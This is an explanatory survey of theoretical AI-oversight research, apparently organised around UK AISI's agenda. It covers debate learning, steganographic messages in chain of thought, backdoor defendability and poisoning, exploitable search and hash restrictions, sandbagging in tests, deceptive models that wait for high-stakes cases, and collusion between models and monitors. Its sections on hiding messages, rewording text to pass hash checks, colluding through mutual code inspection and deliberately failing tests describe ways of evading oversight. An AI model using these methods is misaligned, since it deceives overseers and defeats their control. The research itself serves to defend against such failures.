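Lechner and colleagues argue that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight. In their view, theorists have mostly studied whether a judge can check an answer and neglected how a model learns to give the right one. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people by solving the hardest problems in NP or PSPACE, because most theorists think no physical computer can solve them efficiently. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably succeeds because it has learned which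 shapes occur in nature. This objection applies most strongly to the 2018 debate protocol. Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate allow for debaters with limited computing power, but their theorems don't explain how the debaters learn.

In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters don't know how the judge decides. They know only a class of possible judges. Each judge determines the right answer to every question, namely the one that a Proposer could always get that judge to accept, whatever the Responder said. Each round has four steps:

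1. The debaters receive a yes-or-no question.
2. The Proposer predicts the answer.
3. The Proposer and the Responder exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. They learn the judge's verdict, but never the right answer.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each prediction. If there are 1,000 possible rules, it can predict whatever most of the rules still consistent with those answers predict. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. Debaters can't do this because they don't know when they are wrong. They have to track how many mistakes they would have made under each judge who is still possible.

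The main theorem uses a quantity called the debate learning dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force if it chooses the questions and verdicts as the debates go on, and decides only at the end which of the remaining judges was the real one. Lechner and colleagues prove that two cooperating debaters who don't use randomness can learn with a limited number of mistakes if and only if the dimension is finite. The smallest limit the debaters can guarantee equals the dimension. The theorem doesn't restrict how much computation the debaters need.

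For debaters who compete, the paper gives a simple bound:

mistakes ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret

The Proposer's regret is the number of debates she loses, and the Responder's is the number he loses but could have won. If the Proposer gives a wrong answer, either she loses or the Responder misses a chance to refute her, so every wrong answer adds to one debater's regret. An exploration guarantee that limited both debaters' regret would therefore limit the number of wrong answers.

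Training the Responder to minimise his worst-case losses isn't enough, because he loses every debate against a perfect Proposer, so all his strategies are equally good by that standard. In one example, the judge treats one of two possible arguments as decisive and otherwise gives whatever verdict the Responder asks for. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, she may win the first debate with a wrong answer and never change it. On average, at least a quarter of her answers are then wrong. A Responder who minimises regret always asks for the opposite verdict to the Proposer's, and the expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.5, however many debates there are.

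Lechner and colleagues also claim that debaters can do better by cooperating than by competing. In their example, competing debaters get half the questions wrong, while cooperating ones get at most one wrong. The example shows that an honest Proposer can lose half her debates. It is less clear why she would answer wrongly, since the right answer to all but one of the questions is the same for every possible judge, and a good Responder can always defeat the wrong answer. Cooperation also assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, but people proposed debate for systems they don't trust.

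The results on mistaken judges are more worrying for the safety case. For some classes of dimension d, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 10 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, the debaters could be wrong about 10% of the time, ignoring constants, however long they train. In ordinary online learning with a finite dimension, the error rate would fall towards 1%. In another of the paper's examples, wrong verdicts in randomly chosen rounds cause at least one and a half times as many wrong answers, whereas Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training. These are worst cases built for a proof, so human judges' mistakes may do much less harm.

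## What did it ask of information theorists and cryptographers?

UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* covers two problems, hidden messages in a model's output and backdoors that a particular "trigger" input sets off. For both, it calls for proofs that some methods of oversight work and proofs that others can't. A company that supervises a model has to rely on what it can read in the output or find by inspecting the model, and information theorists and cryptographers can work out what the model could hide from the company.

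### Messages in ordinary text

One safety measure is to monitor everything a model writes, including the reasoning it writes out before answering (its chain of thought). Steganography, hiding a message in innocent-looking text, would defeat this. If a model writes 100 sentences and can choose freely between "big" and "large" in each, it can hide 100 bits, enough for a 12-character password.

UK AISI asks for theoretical bounds on how much information can be hidden in natural language. Entropy gives a simple bound. If writers normally choose "big" over a synonym nine times in ten, each choice can hide at most 0.47 bits on average without changing how often the two words appear. But nobody knows the exact distribution of ordinary text, so a monitor can't identify suspicious frequencies with certainty.

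A company could also have a second model paraphrase the text before anyone uses it. Suppose the paraphraser reverses one word choice in ten at random. If the two words are otherwise equally common, each choice still carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the message gets through about half as fast. To stop it completely, the paraphraser has to make every choice without regard to the original word. Even then, a message could survive in the order of the points or the choice of examples, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. UK AISI would like proofs of how much such measures achieve.

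It is also unclear whether models can learn the strongest methods. According to UK AISI, these usually need far more consecutive steps of computation than a language model performs internally, and training might not reward learning them. But a model might not need a strong method to get past a monitor that isn't designed to detect one, and UK AISI cites experiments from 2025 in which models developed ciphers spontaneously.

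UK AISI asks for a reliable way to filter out false alarms when looking for hidden messages in a model's text. Researchers might occasionally get a model to translate its hidden reasoning into plain language, but many of the translations could be false alarms. Suppose one text in 1,000 hides a harmful plan, and the translations show a plan for 90% of those texts and 5% of the innocent ones. Fewer than 2% of the texts flagged this way would actually hide a plan. This weak evidence is hard to strengthen, because repeating the translation helps only if the false alarms are independent, and a model that mistranslates a text once may well do so again.

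### The defendability game

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that in some cases no feasible inspection can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task for the defender, detecting the trigger when the model receives it.

Let F be a class of functions that answer yes or no. The game has five steps:

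1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger.
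5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. It wins by accepting in the first case and rejecting in the second.

The defender can read the function's full description and see its outputs on random inputs from D. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise defence can be impossible even for very simple classes. Suppose F contains every program that blocks exactly one account number. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original that blocks the trigger account and a "backdoored" version that blocks another random account. In both cases, the defender would see a program that blocks one random account and lets the account in question through, so it could only guess whether the program was backdoored.

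### Defence without limits on computing power

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if income is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher. For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

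max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means that the formula ignores constant factors. The defender can be almost sure of winning when ε is much smaller than 1/d. When ε is around 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change one answer. The new pattern is as ordinary as the old one, so the defender has nothing to go on.

The defender learns a replacement for the function it received. It takes the function's outputs on a random batch of inputs, uses them to predict the output on the input in question, and compares this prediction with the function's actual output. A larger batch makes the prediction more accurate, but is also more likely to include one of the outputs the attacker changed. With batches of about 1/(5ε) inputs, at most one in five contains a changed output. The defender repeats the procedure with new batches and takes a majority vote.

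If d is 10 and ε is 1 in 100,000, each batch has about 20,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. For a neural network with a billion weights, d can be a billion or more, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Many backdoors are that rare, since a trigger of ten random words would appear in far fewer inputs than that. The larger problem is that this method takes exponential time.

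### Defence with limited computing power

A class is efficiently defendable if, for some fixed polynomial p, a polynomial-time method wins with confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), where n is the input length. Every class that is efficiently PAC learnable (learnable from random examples in polynomial time) is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make its predictions.

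The reverse is false, because some classes of functions can be defended even though they can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions whose answers are all random. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn them, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that differs from f only rarely and the defender wins by default. In a less trivial version, each function can also contain one explicit exception. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the exception.

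The class of all polynomial-size circuits is at the other extreme. These circuits can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a given length. Christiano and colleagues prove that this class is not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist: a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a scrambled version came from. In that case, the defender can't do noticeably better than guess, even with the full program and the trigger.

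This rules out a defence that works for every possible model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary trained networks, which are unlikely to be scrambled in this way by accident. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

The agenda's main open problem is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The random functions meet both conditions only with the help of a random oracle that supplies their outputs, and Christiano and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. They suggest studying polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can learn these circuits efficiently, but nobody knows whether they can be defended efficiently.

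### Looking at how the answer was computed

Decision trees nearly answer the question. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defence here is to count the tests and reject the input if there were too many.

Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes the answer for less than 1/2⁶⁰ of inputs. If an input reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and b questions in the backdoored one, then at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs reach the same two leaves. A backdoor that changes the answer for one of these inputs changes it for all of them, so a + b must be more than 60. But a random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more questions in the original tree, so the trigger almost always needs more than 30 in the backdoored one. A defender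 who rejects every input that needs 30 or more questions will almost never be wrong.

This is much faster than learning the tree, since the defender evaluates the tree only once. But it doesn't settle the open question, because nobody seems to know whether decision trees are efficiently learnable in this setting.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like to see more defences of this kind, but the idea is hard to extend. For a logical formula, a defender might look for an unusual pattern of signals inside it. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every pattern at every gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so no pattern looks unusual when the trigger is present. The defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the backdoor.

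The research on backdoors is partly an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well as long as it sees signs that it is in training. The cooperative model corresponds to f, the deceptive one to f*, and an input without those signs to the trigger. But the defences based on learning depend on the trigger being random, and a deceptive model's trigger need not be. These defences also use a process similar to the one that produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might carry over better to deceptive alignment, because it could detect the part of the model that works out whether it is in training. Unlike the defender in the game, the company also knows how it trained the model. Christiano and colleagues hope that researchers will study games in which the defender has such knowledge.

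### Backdoors installed through training data

Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write the backdoored function directly. Kaneko's October 2026 preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels on some of its training data, and gets a much better result for the defender.

The defender wants to recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, because if it only blocks the triggers it has seen, an attacker who knows the rule can keep producing new ones. Kaneko proves that an attacker can't use labelled examples to install a rule that is both effective and infeasible to recover. Training that installs a rule this way is also a way of learning it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get its own copy. If the attacker's backdoor misses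 2% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, the copy will be wrong at most 2% of the time.

A rule that nobody can learn would be safe from the defender, but the attacker couldn't install it either. Adding a secret key to the rule doesn't change this, because the key can affect the model's weights only through the labels. Kaneko tested a learnable rule and one chosen to be hard to learn on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together for the learnable rule, but both stayed at chance for the other.

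The proof assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and already has labelled triggers. A company might get these by investigating an incident or from testers who deliberately attack the model, but they would be hard to find if triggers were rare. When Kaneko used labels from an existing method of searching for triggers, the defender needed more examples, and the gap grew as the rule became more complex. The result also excludes attackers who edit the weights, so it doesn't contradict the barrier for general circuits. It doesn't obviously apply to a model that becomes deceptive on its own, because nobody labelled that model's training data with a trigger rule.

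### Removing a backdoor without finding it

UK AISI also asks what else could work against backdoors. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock with 100 positions but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, you pick a random number, say 57, and ask the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 on this clock. You then ask for 77 + 73, which is 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if you repeat this with many random numbers, the majority answer will almost certainly be correct. Someone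 who tampered with the answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because you would almost never ask for that sum.

For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues define success by comparison with a "canonical" model, one that the user would be happy to have, such as a model the user had trained personally. The cleaned model must be accurate and behave essentially the same as the canonical model, whichever accurate model the supplier provided and even if the supplier chose it maliciously. The user can check the supplied model's accuracy on a modest random sample, so the only security assumption concerns the task itself.

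For instance, suppose the right answer is close to a linear function of n features, as it might be for house prices. To get a clean prediction for one house, the user queries the supplied model on many pairs of random houses that lie on a straight line with it, extrapolates from each pair, and takes the median. This needs no new data, and the number of pairs doesn't grow with n. Querying the model on similar houses would be less safe, because an attacker targeting this house could have changed the predictions for all of them.

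The basic method needs a very accurate supplied model, because small errors grow during extrapolation. The model must be about 20n times as accurate as the final answer needs to be, where n is the number of features. With 100 features and a tolerance of £1,000, it would have to be within 50 pence on almost every house. The attacker can still move the prediction anywhere within the £1,000 tolerance. A second method uses some correctly labelled data to prevent systematic bias and reduce the growth in errors.

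They also show that cleaning a model can take less computation than training one. For decision trees that make at most log₂ n tests, their method runs in polynomial time, whereas a standard algorithm for learning from random examples takes about n^(log₂ n) steps, or roughly 10³⁰ when n is 1,000. The method uses the supplied model only to find which combinations of features matter, then works out their weights from fresh data. But when n is 1,000, the theorem covers only models that are wrong on fewer than one input in 36 million.

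These methods depend on mathematical structure in the task. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the right answers have no structure, cleaning a model using only its answers is no easier than learning from scratch. The tasks people give language models surely have some structure, but nobody has described it in a form these methods could use. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence and suggest looking for larger families of suitable tasks, or using the model's weights as well as its answers.

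### Choosing among good answers

A model can also do harm through its choice among good answers, as in Pfau's example of a research adviser that never mentions one promising line of research. Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). The AI Security Institute lists the problem under complexity theory, but information theory offers one way to define it.

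A model that gets nearly the highest possible reward on average still has some freedom in choosing its answers. Pfau and Irving consider that it might use this freedom to pursue a second, secret reward or to send a message. If each question has 1,024 equally good answers, each choice can carry 10 bits, so 100 answers can carry 1,000 bits. Holland and colleagues' debater sends a message by revealing a hidden fact through slightly biased estimates.

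Pfau and Irving care mainly about the secret reward, though the message is easier to define because the definition doesn't have to specify that reward. They argue that, roughly, a method that makes it impossible for a model to send long messages would also make it difficult for the model to pursue other goals. But a model that leaves the same security flaw in every program sends no message, so measuring the information in a model's choices would not be enough to show that they are harmless.

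### Why hashing the text fails

Theorists often limit free choice with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. A company could accept only answers whose hash begins with k zeros. About one text in 2ᵏ qualifies, so the model would seem to have few answers to choose from.

The AI Security Institute points out that the model can keep the content of its preferred answer and change only the wording until the hash fits. With k = 20, it would need about a million attempts, and choosing between two synonyms in 20 places gives it about that many versions.

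A larger k doesn't solve the problem. A model could hide flaws across hundreds of lines of code by varying spaces, comments and variable names, so Pfau and Irving think k might have to be in the thousands. Even with k = 1,000, finding a text that qualifies would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts, so an honest model couldn't find one either.

The restriction therefore has to apply to the parts of an answer that matter. For research advice, the company might hash only the list of recommended experiments and ignore the wording. But someone has to decide which parts matter, and the model can also mislead the company about how many good answers there are. Suppose there are 1,024 good lists, so a 10-bit restriction would leave about one. If the model pretends that it can find only 16, the company will impose a 4-bit restriction, which leaves the model about 64 good lists to choose from. The AI Security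 Institute asks for restrictions that resist this kind of deliberate underperformance.

### Proving that a choice is harmless

The alternative is to prove that the model makes no use of its freedom. One way to state this is that, for every side goal S that the model could pursue,

E[S(model's answers)] ≤ E[S(random good answers)] + α

where α is small. The model's answers would then serve no hidden goal much better than a random selection of equally good answers. The proof would have to cover whole series of answers, not just single ones. It would also need a way to compare the model with random good answers, although nobody can list them all.

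Pfau and Irving propose a game intended to have this property at equilibrium:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the test doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and passes the test.

Suppose there are 100 equally good answers and Alice gives one of them 30% of the time. Bob can label that answer evil, offer another and win 30% of the games. If Alice chooses uniformly at random, he wins only 1%. With unlimited computing power, the equilibrium is for Alice to choose uniformly at random.

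Entropy penalties, which reward a model for varying its output, have the same ideal solution. In practice, however, a model can satisfy them by changing variable names while leaving the same flaw in every program. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, so that Alice needs to vary only the properties people can describe. The game fails if a short prompt can't describe every dangerous property, or if Alice and Bob collude.

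Random choice isn't necessarily safe either. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, which guarantees only that half of Alice's answers are good. A commenter objected that the game might make a well-behaved Alice worse, because Bob could label good answers evil and push her towards bad ones. The reply was that if nearly all high-scoring answers are harmless, an Alice who is always harmless is already close to random. The game might also stop Alice from choosing flaws that all serve the same purpose, even if some flaws remain. That would help against slow sabotage, but not when one flaw is enough for a catastrophe.

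The same commenter preferred to penalise a model for answers that a competent human would be unlikely to give. This directly discourages strange answers, but it needs a steady supply of human work and may limit the model to human ability.

Pfau and Irving didn't know whether their game would still work for players with limited computing power, but they proposed an experiment that could provide evidence. Researchers would train a model on code with security flaws, then train it further in the game. If the rate of flaws returned to normal after a number of steps proportional to the number of flawed examples, Pfau and Irving would be fairly confident that the method was useful.

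## What did it ask of game theorists and economists?

Pfau and Irving's game is meant to change a model's choices by changing what the model gains from them. Economists design rules of this kind for auctions, employment contracts and regulated firms, and they expect people to look for loopholes. The AI Security Institute asks economists to do the same for AI agents. It also asks what an agent reveals, what unforeseen things it might do, how limits on its reasoning affect its choices, and whether several agents can collude.

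### Persuasion without lying

Information design studies who should learn what. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the full result.

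Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts those 30 if the investigation is complete. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people.

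The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she is still right about only 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

An AI model could do something similar by choosing which tests to run on a program before a company decides whether to release it. AISI asks what rules would make it worthwhile for a model to reveal more. If the judge could commit to convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the investigation that best served the prosecutor would incriminate only one innocent defendant in 21, and the judge would decide 97 out of 100 cases correctly. A human judge might struggle to follow this rule, because she would rather convict someone who is 60% likely to be guilty than acquit them, but a company could write the rule into its software.

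An opponent could help too. If a defence lawyer could order a complete investigation of everyone incriminated, the 30 innocent people would go free and the prosecutor would gain nothing from the trick. Debate relies on the same idea, and it fails if the opponent can't find the evidence.

AISI also asks how much the result depends on its assumptions. If the judge thinks only 25% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor plans for 30%, an incriminating result raises her estimate to just 44%, and she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the share of guilty defendants and knows only that the court convicts 40%. A company might therefore benefit from keeping a model uncertain about how the company will judge the evidence.

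### When the judge can retrain the prosecutor

In this theory, the prosecutor's aims never change, but a company can retrain a model that misleads it. A model that can predict retraining has an incentive to avoid being caught.

Suppose a model gains points each time it misleads the company, which notices one time in ten and then permanently removes the model's motive to mislead. If every case is worth 1 point, the model can never expect more than 10 points from future cases. A 10% risk of losing them is an expected loss of at most 1 point, which is no more than it gains by misleading the company now. It therefore does so from the start, and the company soon catches it. But if a later case is worth 20 points, the same risk is an expected loss of 2 points, so the model stays honest until that case arrives, and the company can't use its good record to predict what it will do when the stakes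 are high.

One remedy is to limit what the AI agent remembers. An agent that remembers passing a test knows that the next task is real, but one that can't tell whether it has already been tested has to behave the same way in the test and the real task. If it misbehaves, it may fail the test and never reach the real task. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, which the agenda cites, concludes that without a prior commitment from the tester, testing helps only if the agent's recall is imperfect.

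AISI also asks what to reward when a forecast affects the event it predicts. Suppose an AI system forecasts the chance that savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If it forecasts 5%, they stay calm and the chance is 5%, whereas a forecast of 99% makes them panic and raises the chance to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared error is about 0.048 for the first and 0.010 for the second, so a system trained to minimise this error would forecast 99% and cause the panic.

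*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies another conflict, in which a company scores the accuracy of an AI system's stated confidence but also uses that confidence to decide how much the system may do alone. If the system is 70% sure and says 90%, its average squared error rises by only 0.04. That penalty may be too small to outweigh the benefit of more freedom.

### Contracts for agents with unknown options

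Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks how an employer should pay an agent who may have options she doesn't know about. Suppose she pays him a third of what he produces. She knows one of his options, which would produce £1,500 on average and cost him £100 in effort, leaving him with £400. He will choose another option only if it also leaves him with at least £400, so his pay will average at least that much whatever he does. Since she keeps £2 for every £1 she pays him, she is sure of at least £800 on average.

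In general, if his share is α and his best known option gives him V, her guarantee is

V · (1 − α)/α

Other contracts can be much riskier. Suppose she offered a £500 bonus for producing at least £600. The known option would still leave him with £400, but if he could produce exactly £600 without effort, he would do that instead and she would keep only £100. Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays a fixed share. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an employer can sometimes do far better by choosing at random among several linear contracts.

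In Carroll's model, the worst an agent can do is produce nothing. AISI points out that an AI agent might do severe harm. Suppose the agent finds an effortless method that has a 99% chance of producing £1,500 and a 1% chance of causing £1 million of damage. His pay can't fall below zero, so he expects £495 from this method and prefers it. His employer loses about £9,000 on average.

She could recover a guarantee by paying him a share of everything he might have destroyed but didn't. Under the best such contract, she pays him about £10,000 for £1,500 of work and is guaranteed only that her average loss won't exceed about £18,400. She would do better not to hire him. AISI therefore asks for the best compromise between reducing the chance of harm and keeping the agent useful.

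One possibility is to train agents to care little about the future. Suppose an agent loses 1 point now by taking control of extra computers, but gains 0.1 points in every later period. If it values each period at 99% of the one before, the later gains are worth 9.9 points. At 50%, they are worth 0.1 points, so the agent won't take control. But writing tests for a program may involve the same trade-off, so a short-sighted agent would skip those too.

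### Limits other than computing power

Debate theory usually models the debaters' limitations as limits on computing power. AISI asks whether other kinds of limitation would lead to different equilibria.

A protocol could have an honest equilibrium for perfect reasoners and still produce nearly random answers from slightly careless ones. In one standard model of human error, people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the difference is small. If one option is better by g, the odds of choosing it are e^(λg) to 1, where λ measures how careful the person is. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate with six levels of majority votes, honesty was worth only 1/38 of the last stake. If that stake is 1 and λ is 10, a debater who could gain the whole stake by being honest would almost always be honest, but one who could gain only 1/38 would be honest 57% of the time.

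Poor memory could also lead an honest debater to contradict herself, and the rules would punish her as if she had lied.

AISI also asks what it means for one model to be more capable than another. Some plans for scalable oversight use a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. A supervisor with enough time can check the work of a model that is just faster, but if the stronger model relies on concepts the supervisor can't learn, extra time won't help and oversight fails at that point in the chain.

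### Agents that can read each other's code

Suppose two AI models review each other's programs, and each has hidden a flaw that benefits it. If both stay silent, each gets 3 points. If both report the other's flaw, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Reporting earns a model more points whatever the other does, so ordinary players would both report, which is what the company wants.

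Now suppose the models can read each other's code before they act. Each can follow the rule "stay silent if the other model's code is identical to mine, and report otherwise". If both follow it, both stay silent and get 3 points. A model that changed its code would be reported and get at most 1 point. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, though it wouldn't be if the models couldn't read each other's code.

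Visible code also makes threats credible, because a program can show that it will carry them out. Economists often rule out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would want to carry out, such as "if you report me, I'll wreck my own project". AISI suggests that this standard approach may be too narrow for AI, and cites a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz on games between programs. AISI also asks how much models should be able to see of each other, and how to stop an agent from colluding with its monitor.

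Because debate is a zero-sum game, the debaters can't both gain from colluding within a single debate. They could still collude if both cared about something outside the debate, such as what the company does with the answer.

Many oversight plans assume that the models are independent, and AISI asks for a precise definition of independence. Correlated errors make a second monitor less useful, but testing for them isn't enough. Two copies of a model might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary attacks and still both ignore an attack they want to succeed. They wouldn't need to communicate, because each could predict the other's choice by considering its own. A useful definition would therefore have to cover what the monitors want and what they know about each other.

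### A theory of agents with unknown aims and abilities

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant from the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, part of their project is about "memory design", which uses developers' ability to make AI systems remember or forget.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a paper supported by the grant and released in September 2026, Bergemann, Koh and Morris study how to set rules for an AI system whose preferences and capabilities are unknown. They note that an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains work. Readers can take the AI's "preferences" literally or just as a summary of consistent behaviour.

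In their model of a single AI agent, events happen in this order:

1. The AI learns its own type, which consists of its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain.
2. It reports a type to the company. In practice, the report could be a test score or a record of past behaviour.
3. The company recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action. It can also forbid actions.
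4. The AI learns more about the situation and acts.

The main assumption is that an AI can deliberately fail a test it could pass, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't pass a test that is beyond its ability.

The central result is a revelation principle. If a company can achieve an outcome with any rules of this kind, it can also achieve it by asking the AI for its type and recommending a plan, with rewards that make honesty and obedience the AI's best choice. Economists therefore only need to search among rules of this simple form. The rewards must also deter an AI from lying and disobeying together, for example by pretending to be weak and then using the ability it hid.

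Rewards cannot produce every behaviour. Suppose a company can see what an AI does but not the situation it faces, and wants it to choose A in situation 1 and B in situation 2. The AI prefers B by 2 points in situation 1, and A by 1 point in situation 2. The company would have to reward A at least 2 points more than B, and B at least 1 point more than A, which is impossible. If the AI instead preferred B by 3 points in situation 2, an extra 2.5 points for A would work.

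The general condition is that the AI must not be able to gain in total by swapping the prescribed actions among situations. A similar condition applies to swapping reports. A computer can check a given policy in polynomial time, but finding the best policy may be much harder.

The revelation principle also covers several agents, but it shows only that good behaviour is one possible equilibrium. There may be others in which the agents collude, and Bergemann and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

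### When testing is worthwhile

Bergemann and colleagues apply the theory to sandbagging. In a version of their example with money, an AI buys supplies for a company, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and the amount spent. The AI knows the right amount but wants to overspend by a fixed sum, so the company sets a spending limit.

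Suppose a weak model can't handle orders above £80 and wants to overspend by £10, while a strong model can handle any order and wants to overspend by £40. If the company knew which model it had, it would set a limit of £80 for the weak one and £60 for the strong one. But if it used a test to find out, the strong model would fail on purpose to get the higher limit. If the two models are equally likely, the company's best option is a limit of about £71 for both, and testing is useless.

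If the weak model is the one that overspends by £40, the best limits are £60 for the weak model and £90 for the strong one. Because the strong model has no reason to fail the test and the weak one can't pass it, the company does as well as if it knew everything about the models.

The value of testing in this model therefore depends on whether stronger AI models are more misaligned. Bergemann and colleagues work out both cases but don't settle which is realistic. The answer matters because, as they point out, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that make deployment depend on such tests.

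They also compare the value of better alignment with that of interpretability, which they define as having less uncertainty about a model's bias. If all amounts are fractions of £100, the best limit is

1 − √(b² + σ²)

where b is the average bias and σ² is its variance, provided that no possible bias is above this limit. Reducing b² or σ² by the same amount has the same effect on the limit. For symmetric uncertainty, progress on either also makes progress on the other more valuable.

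In some cases, though, uncertainty reduces the company's loss. If a model overspends by either £30 or £50 with equal probability, the expected loss is slightly lower than if it always overspends by £40, because the spending limit restrains the more biased version while leaving the other fairly free. A tool that revealed which version the company had could still only help, because the company could then choose a limit to suit.

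### Using one AI to discipline another

Another of their results applies to agents whose beliefs about each other depend on their own type. A company can score each agent's report by how well it fits the others' reports. If rewards can be as large as necessary, this scoring can get the agents to do anything they are able to do. But the company must know what each type of agent believes about the others, which is demanding.

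Competition can also help. Suppose one model is biased towards overspending by £20 and another towards underspending by £20. If the company knows that the biases are opposite but not how large they are, it can base the models' rewards on the difference between their spending. The difference shows how large the biases are, so the rewards can correct for them and bring both models as close to the right amount as the company likes. However, the company must know exactly how the two biases are related, and the general case is an open problem.

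Their last example is about a weak monitor that can see a strong model's bias but not the right amount to spend. Suppose the monitor is biased towards overspending by £10, and the strong model overspends by either £30 or nothing. If the chance that the strong model overspends is below about 9%, the company should let the monitor only approve or reject the strong model. Between 9% and 12%, it should let the monitor set spending limits, and above 12%, it should let the monitor set rewards. A monitor with more power can correct the strong model better, but it also moves spending towards its own bias.

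The company can avoid this trade-off by letting the monitor choose from a set of reward schemes for the strong model. Each scheme cancels one possible bias in the strong model. Each scheme also rewards an extreme action, such as spending £180, by just enough that the strong model takes it only if the monitor has chosen the wrong scheme. The monitor would dislike that outcome even more than the company's preferred one, so it chooses the right scheme. The company needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

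This solution is elegant, but it seems dangerous outside the theoretical model because an honest mistake by the monitor has the same effect as a lie. If the monitor misjudges the strong model's bias by £5, the strong model takes an extreme action in 5% of cases, which would be unacceptable if that action were catastrophic.

The paper also doesn't answer AISI's question about actions that nobody anticipated. It assumes the company can list every action any AI might take, even though the company doesn't know which of them a particular AI can perform. Bergemann and colleagues mention robustness to unknown abilities as a direction for future work. They cite Fudenberg and Liang (2025) and Dworczak and Smolin (2026), who use similar ideas to decide when to rely on an AI's recommendations.

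### Feedback instead of fixed rules

In Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, the economist Lynne Kiesling welcomed the framework but argued that AI governance also needs continual correction. The model is static, as its authors acknowledge, because the company sets the rules once and the AI responds.

Kiesling's alternative comes from electricity markets in which devices such as water heaters bid for power every few minutes. If too many bid for power at once, the price rises and some of them use less. In a year-long trial with more than 100 households, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%. She adds that somebody must have the authority to revise the market's rules when conditions change, which the model leaves out.

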